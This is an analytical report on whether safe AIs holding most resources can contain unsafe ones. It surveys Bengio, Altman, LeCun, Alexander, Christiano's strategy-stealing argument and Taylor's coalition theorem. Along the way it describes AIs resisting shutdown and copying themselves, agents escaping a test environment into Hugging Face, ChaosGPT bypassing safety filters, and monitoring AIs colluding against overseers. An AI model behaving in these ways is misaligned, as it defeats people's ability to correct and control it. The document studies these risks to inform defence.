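# Whether a majority of safe AIs can limit the damage done by a minority of unsafe ones

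## What the claim says and what it assumes

Many companies, governments and individuals build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some take more care than others. Some of these systems are agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by running software, spending money or sending messages, without a person approving each step. A safe AI does what its legitimate overseers intend and accepts correction from them. An unsafe AI may cause serious harm because its developers designed it badly, it escaped its operators, or someone built it to do harm. If both exist at once, it matters whether the safe ones protect people from the unsafe ones.

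A common and hopeful view is that if enough developers build AIs with mutual oversight, the unsafe AIs that other people build will do less catastrophic damage. Mutual oversight means that AIs observe one another, report wrongdoing, refuse to assist it and help to restrain the AI responsible. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has an imagined sceptic make nearly this argument. The sceptic objects that limiting access to powerful AI would deprive the world of a diverse population of safe AIs that could fight a dangerous one. These safe AIs would hopefully be the majority, since accidents and ill-intentioned people are exceptions. Bengio expects a large and diverse set of safe AIs "of comparable intelligence" to help against a dangerous one, but he would not trust this defence alone.

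A safe majority means that safe AIs hold most of the relevant resources, chiefly computing power and the money that buys it. The number of safe models is a poor measure because computing power largely determines how many copies can run and how fast they work. If nine out of ten developers build safe AIs but the tenth owns most of the world's data centres, most models are safe but have only a minority of the computing power.

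The claim is also a comparison, and its baseline is the damage the same world would suffer without the overseeing AIs. Adding AI projects can shift that baseline, because some of the new projects may be careless.

### Why safe design leaves the question open

Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that AI could still be dangerous after researchers learn how to build it safely. He starts from two hypotheses. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer with human learning abilities would overtake people, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read far more than anyone could. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. He concludes that someone could build a superintelligent system (one smarter than humans across the board) that sets its own goals, and that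 it could do catastrophic harm if those goals did not reliably include human well-being. This argument applies even if a safe design exists, because someone could build a system without using it.

Bengio concedes that people may never build a dangerous system even if they could. His simplest reason for expecting that someone will is that, if the recipe were public and the hardware cheap, one or a few people who want mass death would be enough. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, recall the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released poison on the Tokyo subway in 1995 in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. It shows that some people have had such a motive, but it also fell far short of the cult's aim. Bengio worries that AI would give such people the means they have lacked.

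The danger can also arise without malice. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) lists reasons why even good regulation would leave gaps: some jurisdictions will have weak rules or none, companies and armies under competitive pressure will skimp on safety, other developers will be negligent, and the rules may arrive late. He concludes that humanity needs a "Plan B" beyond regulation, and he proposes defensive AIs as part of it.

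The point can be put as arithmetic. In his *FAQ*, Bengio asks experts to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that society and its rules do not change much:

- A: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone deliberately instructs such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its users did not intend.
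- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences prevent the catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

If B and C are both one half, which are invented values, the bracket comes to 0.75. If every well-meaning developer then adopted a perfect method of safe design, C would drop to zero and the bracket would fall to 0.5, cutting the risk by a third. The remaining risk depends on malicious users and on D, and the safe-majority claim is in effect a proposal to raise D by adding a defence that does not yet exist. The formula is crude because it treats B and C as independent and counts only one contest between attack and defence, whereas a world with many unsafe AIs would need its defences to hold repeatedly.

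### Where unsafe AIs come from

A design error occurs when a developer means well but the system pursues a goal the developer didn't intend. In Bengio's example, people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of the human population. It does this because its instructions weren't clear enough about what counts as harm, and because people were the main obstacle to fixing the problem.

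Loss of control begins when operators can no longer correct a system or shut it down. Bengio writes that an AI with a goal of self-preservation would resist being switched off, and might copy itself across many computers and seek the electricity it needs. In the narrow sense, a rogue AI is an unsafe AI that acts outside anyone's control. Bengio uses the term more broadly to include an AI that carries out a human's murderous orders.

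Someone can make an AI unsafe on purpose, without any error. Hendrycks and colleagues report that one month after GPT-4's release in 2023, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to destroy humanity. It collected research on nuclear weapons and posted messages meant to influence people. ChaosGPT was harmless because it could not plan over long periods, break into computers or spread, but the episode showed that someone would try to use an AI this way.

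These origins can overlap. A malicious builder may lose control of the resulting AI, and a design error may let a system escape. Hendrycks and colleagues also count competitive races and organisational accidents among the sources of catastrophic risk. Both fit under the headings above because they help to explain why developers make errors or lose control. Concentration of power falls outside those headings, and Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists it separately from chaos caused by weak actors and loss of control to rogue AIs. A population of obedient AIs that monitor one another might do nothing to prevent concentration of power.

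A psychopathic AI is an unsafe AI that pursues its goals without regard for harm to others, whatever its builder intended. The word describes conduct and implies nothing about an inner life. A climate AI that kills people to cut emissions would be psychopathic even if its makers were benevolent. An AI that wrecks a hospital's network through incompetence would be unsafe but not psychopathic. A psychopathic AI that still obeys a criminal owner would not be rogue in the narrow sense.

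### One safe AI and a safe world

Making one AI safe is a different task from making the world safe from all AIs. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call a solution local if it affects only one AI, for instance by giving it good goals or confining it, and global if it affects any AI that might appear anywhere. A local solution becomes global only if something extends its effect to all AIs, such as an international agreement or the first AI built on that solution becoming the sole world power.

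Another route is to sell a method that aligns any AI with its creator's wishes. Turchin and colleagues note that such a method would attract every sensible developer because it protects the creator too. But a creator with a dangerous or selfish goal could also buy it. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the "bad principal problem". An AI that faithfully serves someone who wants to misuse it is not safe for the world, so the definition of a safe AI has to mention *legitimate* overseers.

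Turchin and colleagues sort global solutions mainly by how many AIs exist. Governments might ban advanced AI, the first superintelligent AI might prevent all others, many AIs might balance and police one another, or humans might become part of the AI systems. The safe-majority claim is a version of the policing idea, which they call a "net of AIs". The net could restrain any single rogue AI because its combined intelligence would be greater, much as an immune system checks a cancerous cell. They add that because the net would include many different goals, a mistake in one AI's goals would not decide everything.

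The net of AIs that Turchin and colleagues describe requires less of its members than a safe majority does. The AIs in a safe majority accept human correction, whereas some of those in the net may have goals that are bad for people, as long as all of them gain from cooperation and have a peaceful way to settle conflicts. An argument that AIs would keep a balance of power among themselves therefore doesn't show that people would be safe under it. Turchin and colleagues leave open whether such a net would be stable, collapse into war between AIs or end in the dictatorship of one AI.

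Relying on a safe majority is appealing because it would not require everyone's consent. *Alignment Is Not All You Need* points out that global coordination, one alternative, is slow and hard to agree on, particularly where defectors stand to gain and enforcement is weak.

### What counts as limiting the damage

"Limiting the damage" can mean fewer harmful incidents, a smaller typical incident, or no irreversible catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues define an existential risk as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, including permanent dystopia as well as extinction.

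The number of incidents and their average cost can fall while the chance of an irreversible catastrophe stays the same. A hypothetical country has 1,000 serious AI-caused incidents a year, mostly fraud and network intrusion, at an average cost of $10 million. Safe AIs take over the monitoring of banks and networks. Incidents fall to 100 a year and the average cost to $1 million, so annual losses drop from $10 billion to $100 million. There is also a 1 per cent chance each year that an unsafe AI helps someone to release an engineered pathogen from which civilisation would not recover, and the better monitoring does not reduce it. The country has cut its ordinary losses by 99 per cent, but its chance of an irreversible catastrophe over fifty years is still about 40 per cent.

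The reverse can also happen. Defenders who guard only the few routes to irreversible harm might prevent the harm that matters most without reducing petty crime. Bengio clearly means this third sense when he calls even the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe unacceptable. But bare survival is a low standard, and Turchin and colleagues, who rank outcomes by human well-being, consider a world unacceptable if a group of people survives and may partly rebuild civilisation.

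### What has to be true

For a safe majority to prevent an irreversible catastrophe that would otherwise happen, six things have to hold together.

1. The safe AIs really are safe. In 2023 Bengio wrote that nobody knew how to guarantee this, and that even slight misalignment could lead a defensive AI to seek power or its own preservation. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposes a way around the problem: monitors that are not agents at all, and that are built to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Whether oversight by AIs reduces risk or "merely relocate[s] it" is a doubt that *Preventing the Apocalypse with Power Distribution Theory* raises about its own proposal.

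2. They outweigh the unsafe ones in capability as well as in number. The scenario that most concerns Bengio is an algorithmic improvement that lifts one system far above all others, in which case a majority of weaker AIs may count for little.

3. They notice the threat. An open-weight model is one whose parameters its developer has published, so that anyone can run or alter it, and someone who does so on private machines may show outsiders very little. Silence is occasionally a clue. Turchin and colleagues mention that German scientists stopped publishing on uranium in 1939, which hinted at work on a bomb. A hint of that kind does not tell anyone where to look.

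4. They are willing to act. In practice this means that their training and instructions lead them to report and restrain other AIs, copies of themselves included, rather than ignore the wrongdoing or slip into collusion, in which AIs meant to check each other cooperate against their overseers.

5. They are allowed to act. A defensive AI that obeys its operators can do only what the law permits those operators to do. For that reason *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* doubts whether the "good AI" on which the computer scientist Yann LeCun relies would have permission to stop the bad one.

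6. Defence is feasible in time. A warning about an attack is of limited use if the countermeasure takes months to build and the attack takes days. The cost of causing a given harm compared with the cost of preventing it, known as the offence-defence balance, differs from one kind of attack to another.

If each of the six conditions had a 90 per cent probability of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold about 53 per cent of the time. They are not really independent, so the figure only illustrates how quickly the combined probability falls, even when each condition is likely. Making incidents fewer or smaller requires much less, since even a monitor that catches only half of all frauds does some good.

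People who have thought about the claim disagree mostly over which of these conditions will fail. Some hold that a safe majority would contain the rest because it would have far more computing power, money and institutional support. Others hold that one dangerous AI is enough, because some attacks take far fewer resources to launch than to stop. A third view is that AIs will not police each other reliably, either because they collude or because they share the same flaws. The last view is that the outcome depends on how long defenders have a capability before unsafe AIs get it.

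## The case that a majority of safe AIs can contain the rest

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to give away whatever it developed. The journalist Steven Levy asked its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whether that promise would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and together they can contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried instead about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. The exchange appears in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), where the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues against Altman's answer.

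Altman reasoned that most AIs will behave well because most people are decent. In the same interview, which Elektor Magazine quotes, Musk compared AI to email and phone applications, which people come to regard as extensions of themselves. If every AI carries out one person's will in this way, most AIs will behave as decently as most people do. But the argument applies only to AIs that do carry out their users' will, so it deals with malicious users better than with incompetent builders.

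Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in an interview with TIME in January 2024 that smarter, good AIs would take down a badly behaved one, whether it was bad by design error or on purpose. He compared the good AIs to police and armies. Asked what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate programmed that goal into an AI, he replied that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI". He expected the good AIs to be smarter because publishing AI as widely as possible, which he favoured, would speed up progress and leave the "bad guys" trailing behind. It is unclear why they would trail, since publication gives them the newest model on the same day as everyone else. The lead would have to come from something they lack, such as computing power or skilled staff.

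The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns almost anywhere and policing continues anyway. That is a fair reply, but a country with working police can still have many shootings. The comparison is more persuasive on a point LeCun didn't make, which is that police depend on a public that locks its doors, reports anything suspicious and refuses to sell explosives to strangers. If safe AIs took similar precautions throughout the economy, very few of them would have to fight another AI.

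The physicist and novelist David Brin develops this idea in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023) as "reciprocal accountability", in which rivals keep each other honest because each gains by exposing the others' faults. Courts, markets and science already work this way. Someone facing a brilliant hostile lawyer hires another lawyer rather than trying to out-argue him. Brin thinks that people who cannot follow what a superhuman AI is doing could likewise rely on competing AIs to expose it, if those AIs gain from doing so. An AI must be identifiable to be rewarded or penalized, so he wants each one to have a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware. People and other AIs could then refuse to deal with any AI that lacked one.

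Brin's scheme requires less of the AIs than Altman's, because it needs them to be rivals but not necessarily good. However, rival AIs might gain more by colluding than by exposing each other. Someone would also have to decide which AI's accusation was true, just as a client who can't follow either lawyer depends on a judge.

Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann share Brin's dislike of central control. They look for ways to reduce the risks from AI and advanced nanotechnology without putting one body in charge of everything, since that body could fail or become oppressive. Their approach depends on computer security, because spreading computers among many independent owners protects nobody if an intruder can take over almost any of them. Containing unsafe AIs would not by itself give people a secure place in an economy where AI does nearly everything better. Human labour would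 have little advantage in such an economy but returns on capital would be extraordinary, so Peterson, Miller and Duettmann suggest gradually distributing tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space.

### How oversight reaches an AI that never agreed to it

An unsafe AI has no reason to join any agreement safe AIs make to watch one another, but it still has to operate in a world that other people and their AIs largely run. Suppose an AI has copied itself out of the company that built it and onto one rented server, and intends to release a pathogen. It needs money, much more computing power, and a laboratory to do the physical work.

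The simplest defence is for safe AIs to refuse to trade with an unsafe AI or provide it with services. The unsafe AI needs an account to hold money, a cloud company to rent it processors and a contract laboratory to accept its order. If safe AIs handle customers for most of these businesses, they can turn away anyone who cannot show that they have a responsible human owner. This defence does not require the unsafe AI's consent.

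Refusal by most sellers may not stop an unsafe AI, because one willing seller is enough. Suppose ten cloud companies each have a 90 per cent chance, independently of the others, of refusing it. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the AI also needs a bank and a laboratory, and there are ten of each, all equally careful, it has about a 28 per cent chance of finding all three (0.65³), and it might steal what it cannot buy.

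Safe AIs can also refuse to help the escaped AI. It may be a poor programmer or know little biology, and may turn to more capable models for a way into a bank's network or the design of an experiment. A safe model that recognises the purpose will refuse. The unsafe AI can get around this by splitting the work into requests that look harmless individually, or by using an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it refuses nothing. Open-weight models are now large. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI published all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Refusal therefore denies the unsafe AI only the capabilities that the best guarded models have and the best downloadable ones lack, so it helps much more if downloadable models are several years behind than if they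 are a few months behind.

Reporting makes refusal much more effective. In the example, the bank's AI sees transfers through newly opened accounts, the cloud company's AI sees a customer who will not speak by phone, and the laboratory's AI sees an order from a firm with no history. Each has innocent explanations, but an investigator who receives all three reports has good reason to look further.

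The invented figures show how much protection reporting could add. Suppose that the AI approaches suppliers one by one, that each supplier who refuses also reports it half the time, and that one report ends the attempt. Each approach then has a 10 per cent chance of being accepted and a 45 per cent chance of being reported. The AI's chance of finding a willing cloud company before it is reported is therefore only about 18 per cent (0.10 ÷ 0.55). Its chance of getting the money, the computing power and the laboratory is about 0.6 per cent, compared with 28 per cent when suppliers refuse but don't report it.

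This is probably the best argument for mutual oversight, but the calculation favours the defenders by assuming that someone acts on every report and that the suppliers' judgements are independent. If the suppliers all use the same flawed model, a trick that works one time in ten will work on all of them whenever it works on one, and the unsafe AI's chance of getting everything rises from 0.6 to 10 per cent. Whether AIs would make such reports, especially about copies of themselves, is a separate problem.

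Reports can also come late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's technical lead for AI security, recounts in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that OpenAI had detected earlier breakouts inside the company and thought it had fixed the problem. Hugging Face eventually discovered the intrusion, but the whole episode had unfolded over many weeks.

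Defenders can harden targets without finding the unsafe AI, or even knowing that it exists. Safe AIs can search the bank's and the cloud company's software for weaknesses and repair them, so that the escaped AI cannot steal money or the processors it failed to buy. Other AIs can help laboratories check orders and health agencies prepare for an outbreak. Saxe thinks AI has so far favoured defenders in cybersecurity, because it can repair flaws in bulk and monitor networks better than people can.

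OpenAI now puts much of its effort into using AI for defence. In May 2026 it announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that vetted developers and United States government partners would get wider access to its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for work on biodefence and pandemic preparedness. Its October 2026 blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. The blueprint proposes that governments require AI developers, the services that host models, the businesses that deploy them and their users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI sells the kind of tool it recommends, so its enthusiasm deserves some scepticism. Still, the proposal is a concrete version of what Altman described loosely in 2015, and it concedes that good AIs will not contain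 unsafe ones unprompted.

Finally, safe AIs can act directly against the unsafe one. This is easiest when a business controls the property involved. A cloud company's AI can shut down the server the unsafe AI rents, a bank's AI can freeze its account, and a laboratory's AI can cancel its order. If the unsafe AI has only one copy, shutting down its server stops it. If it has copied itself to machines whose owners protect it, or to another country, someone would have to break into those machines, and the law severely limits who may do that.

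*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a post, labelled by LeCun as not really serious, in which he proposes that if anyone built a malevolent general AI, others should build a narrow AI whose only skill was destroying it. He argues that, given equal computing power, the narrow AI would win because it would devote all its resources to destroying its opponent, while the opponent would have to use some of its own to take over the world.

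LeCun was joking, but his proposal deserves serious attention because specialists often do beat generalists at the specialist's task. However, the unsafe AI could hide, and the narrow AI would then have to find every copy, since a single surviving copy is enough for the unsafe AI to persist. The proposal also assumes equal computing power, and the unsafe AI may have chosen to act at a time when it has more. Muehlhauser did not address the proposal itself, since it was a joke, but he disputed the premise that the danger comes from malevolence. He was worried about AIs that harm people incidentally while pursuing some other goal. Such an AI might look like an ordinary business until late in its plan, and until then the narrow AI would have nothing to attack.

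Together, the five defences can work even if no single one is reliable. The escaped AI has to find a careless bank, cloud company and laboratory, get help from a model that doesn't object, avoid suspicion throughout, and then attack targets that safe AIs have been strengthening. Each step gives the defenders another chance to stop it. The argument is much weaker for an AI that can skip steps. An unsafe AI owned by a government or a rich company, for example, already has money, processors and laboratories.

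### Why a rogue AI would have to beat other AIs too

Most of a rogue AI's advantages over humans disappear if other AIs of similar ability work for the humans. In many stories the rogue AI faces only humans, and it thinks faster than they do, never sleeps and understands their computers better. Safe AIs can read a network's records as fast as the rogue AI can alter them, and they can work out what it is likely to try next because they could think of the same plan. Even AIs that don't care about people might oppose it, because if it seized the world's data centres, they would lose them too. Turchin and colleagues' net of AIs relies partly on this self-interest.

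The engineer Eric Drexler makes the most careful version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He doubts that superhuman AI must be a single agent with its own goals. It could instead be a large collection of services, each doing a limited task such as designing a circuit or checking a program for errors. People could use those services to build superhuman defences before there was a superintelligent agent to interfere. Drexler concludes that even a misaligned superintelligence need not be able to take over a world that has prepared for it.

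Drexler's conclusion applies only to a well-prepared world. If the services exist but nobody uses them for defence, the rogue AI will face opponents who are weaker than they could have been. Altman's 2015 answer did not mention preparation, which on Drexler's account is most of what containment requires.

The argument also applies mainly to AIs that want power. An AI that wants to run the world must defeat everyone who objects and keep defeating them. One that only wants to cause damage, like the AI in the pathogen example, needs just one attack to get past the safe AIs.

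### Alexander's objections and the replies

Alexander's essay opens with an alternative history in which some wealthy people in the 1920s fear that a single nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They pay for research into a version that anyone can make from car parts, although it destroys half the world if the maker gets a detail wrong. They post the instructions to every household, which prevents a monopoly but leads to the destruction of both hemispheres within a week.

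He then describes AI development as a race between "Dr. Good", who tests his AI until he is confident in it, and "Dr. Amoral", who doesn't test his. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Writing on Slate Star Codex, he had hoped the race would be unfair because the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries, he loses that lead, and the most careless person in the world sets the pace. This is a problem for the safe-majority claim even if Dr. Good's side is far larger, because ten thousand safe AIs that arrive a year late may be too late to affect the outcome.

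How much a year matters depends on the speed of progress. Alexander worries about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond any human in about a month. He argues from evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands of years to get from there to nuclear weapons. On an imaginary scale of how much evolution it took to produce a mind, he puts cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99 and modern humans at 100, so nearly all the differences that matter lie in the last point. If AI crosses that point quickly, the first to cross it will face rivals still at the chimpanzee level.

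The comparison is suggestive, but engineers are trying to produce intelligence, whereas evolution was not. Engineers may therefore also have covered the distance between cow and chimpanzee faster than evolution did, which would make the last stretch less abrupt by comparison. Alexander grants that if progress is gradual, there will probably be many AIs of roughly equal ability and OpenAI's approach makes the most sense. He adds that a government would probably step in against anyone who became a quarter as powerful as itself, unless the rise was too quick to notice. So he and Altman agree more than the essay's tone suggests, and differ mainly over how likely a hard takeoff is and whether anyone should gamble on not getting one.

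Alexander's other objection applies however fast AI advances. Altman and Levy both discussed who would *use* a superhuman AI, and Alexander replies that nobody yet knew how to make one usable. When Google Maps directs drivers off a cliff, Google corrects the program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist correction. If Dr. Good can't control his own AI, building more AIs only adds to the number that nobody controls, so there would be no safe majority.

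OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever privately accepted much of this. In a message that Willison (2024) reproduces, he wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, not that the company had to share the science.

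The computer scientist Bill Hibbard publicly defended openness in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He also treats the speed of takeoff as a central question and stresses how much computing power the first human-level AI would need. He hoped to turn public opinion overwhelmingly against secret, large-scale AI projects. That addresses a weakness in Alexander's race, since Dr. Amoral may be running a well-funded secret project and may not need Dr. Good's publications.

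So far, events have favoured Altman's forecast of many AIs over Alexander's fear of one. O'Malley (2026) observes in *Only a good guy with an AI can stop a bad guy* that Chinese models have consistently been only months behind American ones. He concludes that defenders will have to use AI to fight AI, because other countries would still be building theirs even if Americans could control their own. A gap of months means that no developer has yet left the others far behind, but also that unsafe AIs may have nearly the same abilities as safe ones. A hard takeoff could still happen, since the years before one would be expected to look gradual.

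Much of Alexander's case is against publishing AI, which is separate from wanting most AIs to be safe. Altman combined the two in 2015 because OpenAI planned to produce many AIs by giving its work away. Dozens of careful developers could instead keep their models private, check each other's systems and publish only fixes. Alexander's point about Dr. Amoral's downloads has little force against that arrangement, but his point about control still applies in full.

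### What Altman and LeCun think in 2026

Altman still opposes concentrated power. News Anyway reports that he said in August 2026 that it would be "very, very bad" for a single company or government to control AI. OpenAI also signed an industry letter against restricting open-weight models. But it keeps its own models proprietary, so he has given up the 2015 promise that anything it developed would be available to everyone.

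Altman has also become more specific about what containment requires. In March he wrote that no company could deal with AI's new threats alone and that they would need a society-wide response, according to TechRadar's *La IA también presentará nuevas amenazas para la sociedad* (2026). In April he told Axios that very capable open-source models with a strong grasp of biology were not far off, and that society would have to withstand terrorist groups that used them to make new pathogens, according to haqqin.az's *Биологическая угроза* (2026). This is Levy's Dr. Evil question again, but this time Altman's answer relies on making society resilient rather than on the good intentions of most people.

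Altman does not expect the protection to be complete. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, reports that in October Altman argued for tolerating some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them. This position is reasonable for fraud, where losses are usually recoverable, but much harder to defend for pathogens. In 2026 Altman still wants many AIs and no single master, as he did originally, but he now expects governments and companies to build the defences deliberately.

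LeCun's position has changed less. Interviewed in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he calls the recent rogue AI incidents "totally preventable". He blames the Hugging Face break-in on "leaky" test environments and says the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. OpenAI, however, says that nobody instructed the agents to target Hugging Face and that they got past controls meant to isolate them. Both accounts could be true if the agents were pursuing an assigned task by a route that nobody wanted. That is the kind of design error Alexander had in mind, and better test environments would contain this error but wouldn't fix it.

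LeCun also still rejects the hard takeoff. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so an all-powerful AI cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The next month he accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of exaggerating the dangers of open models to stay in control, and compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) notes that the Ottoman history is more complicated, and that Amodei denies ever seeking a ban on open-weight models.

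These remarks are consistent with "my good AI against your bad AI", but they emphasize competent engineering more than good AIs that hunt down bad ones. Competent engineering would prevent accidents only at the companies that practise it, so LeCun would still need his police to deal with people who build a dangerous AI on purpose.

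## The argument from superior resources

Altman and LeCun expect the good AIs to win, but neither explains why holding more resources would settle the matter. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, offers a reason. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that unsafe AIs that start with a small share of the world's resources should end with a small share, because whoever holds the rest can use any plan that they can. He writes of "aligned" and "unaligned" AI, which correspond closely to safe and unsafe AI. His argument has four steps:

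1. Unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans with aligned AI control 99 per cent.
2. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI.
3. Whatever strategy the unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, each group has a similar strategy that works about as well.
4. The world then contains 100 equally strong competitors, so each should expect about 1 per cent of the influence, and the humans together should expect about 99 per cent.

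Step 3 is the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano adds that the influence people gain must be "flexible", meaning they can decide later how to use it. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips already knows what its resources are for, whereas people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

The assumption is most plausible for money. If an unsafe AI finds a profitable business, a safe AI can run the same kind of business and pay the profits to people instead. Some strategies, such as working only with those who share one's values, work better for the larger side, so a minority can't copy them from a majority, though a majority can copy them from a minority. Christiano also describes strategies that neither side can easily copy. For example, a parliament's obscure rules might happen to help one faction, and the others could respond only by changing the parliament.

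Christiano imagines safe AIs searching for good plans in the same way as the unsafe AI does, and finding equally good ones. They don't have to steal anything or even watch the unsafe AI, so the name "strategy-stealing" is misleading. It comes from game theory, where one player reasons about using a plan that the opponent could have used. Searching independently answers the worry that an imitator always moves second and can't copy a plan that its opponent keeps secret.

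The argument applies to whoever holds the 99 per cent. If unsafe AIs held it, the same four steps would leave people with 1 per cent. So the argument can show that a safe majority would last, but not how it would come about.

### Taylor's result on coalitions

Christiano takes the idea of dividing into equal groups from the researcher Jessica Taylor, who proved a mathematical version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action, and the rules then divide a fixed prize among them. The division may also depend on some fact about the world that the players don't know. If sᵢ is player i's share, then

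sᵢ ≥ 0 for every player, and s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1.

The game is symmetric if shares depend only on what players do and not on who they are, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, perhaps at random.

Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is any whole number above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. It can do so whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, as long as it knows the other side's strategy.

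In the proof for k = 100, the coalition has 99 per cent of the players and its opponents have 1 per cent. The coalition splits into 99 groups, each the same size as the opposing side, and each group independently follows the opponents' strategy, including any random choices in it. The rules don't distinguish between these groups and the opponents, so all 100 have the same expected share of the prize, 1 per cent. The coalition's expected share is therefore 99 per cent.

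In some games a majority can take nearly everything. Taylor describes one in which each player names a number from 1 to k, and everyone who named the most popular number splits the prize. A majority coalition picks a number at random and all its members name it. Each outsider has a 1 in k chance of naming it too. With k = 100, the outsiders together can expect at most 1 per cent of the prize, even if they make up 49 per cent of the players. So no strategy can guarantee a minority a worthwhile share in every game.

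A slim majority has much less protection than a large one. According to the comments on Taylor's post, a coalition just short of two-thirds of the players may be unable to get more than half the prize. In a five-player game, for example, each player starts with 20 coins and calls heads or tails, and each player in the larger group then pays 10 coins to each player in the smaller group. Two of the players agree always to make opposite calls. If the other three all call heads, they finish with only 30 of the 100 coins. They do best if one of them calls differently from the other two, but they still finish with only 50 coins, although they are 60 per cent of the players. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that safe AIs with 60 per cent of the world's computing power can keep that share.

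Taylor considered the result good news for anyone who expects most powerful AIs to be aligned, but she saw difficulties in applying it. A small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Her proof still holds in that case, because the 99 groups don't need to share secrets with one another. A more serious difficulty is that the best way to gain resources depends on a group's location and what it already has. A group in Norway can't simply repeat what an AI did in Singapore. It would have to copy the AI's method of turning its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor left open how to do that.

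The theorem also requires a prize of fixed size. Christiano thinks this is roughly right for the very long run, since most of the resources that will ever matter are around distant stars that nobody can affect yet. He makes an exception for extinction, which would be a large one for a report on catastrophes caused by AI. Several of the failures he discusses arise from this exception.

### Where copying fails

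Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to start from, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. Some, such as the drift of human values over generations, have little to do with a contest between safe and unsafe AIs, but eight bear on it directly.

He considers the lack of aligned AI the most important. If every capable AI ended up with the goal of making paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. This is Alexander's point that Dr. Good may be unable to control his own AI. In a milder version, safe AI exists but costs more or works more slowly, so a group using it would be weaker than a group with equal resources using unsafe AI.

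Humans are also fragile. An unsafe AI can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people live on, and people can't make the same threat in return. The AI needs electricity, chips and working factories, and Christiano allows that this might prove the greater weakness. But a safe AI has to keep people alive, because it needs them to tell it what they want. He mentions putting people into storage and reviving them later, though he thinks such an extreme measure will almost certainly be unnecessary.

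An attacker who can't kill people might still manipulate them, and if a safe AI does whatever its owner wants, manipulating the owner redirects the AI. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but Christiano suspects they would find this harder to bear than physical isolation. He is more concerned that some ideas are easier to persuade people of than others. Someone with a crude, catchy ideology could then win converts in a way that people with subtler values couldn't copy. He ranks this concern above fragility because it could matter before AI becomes very powerful.

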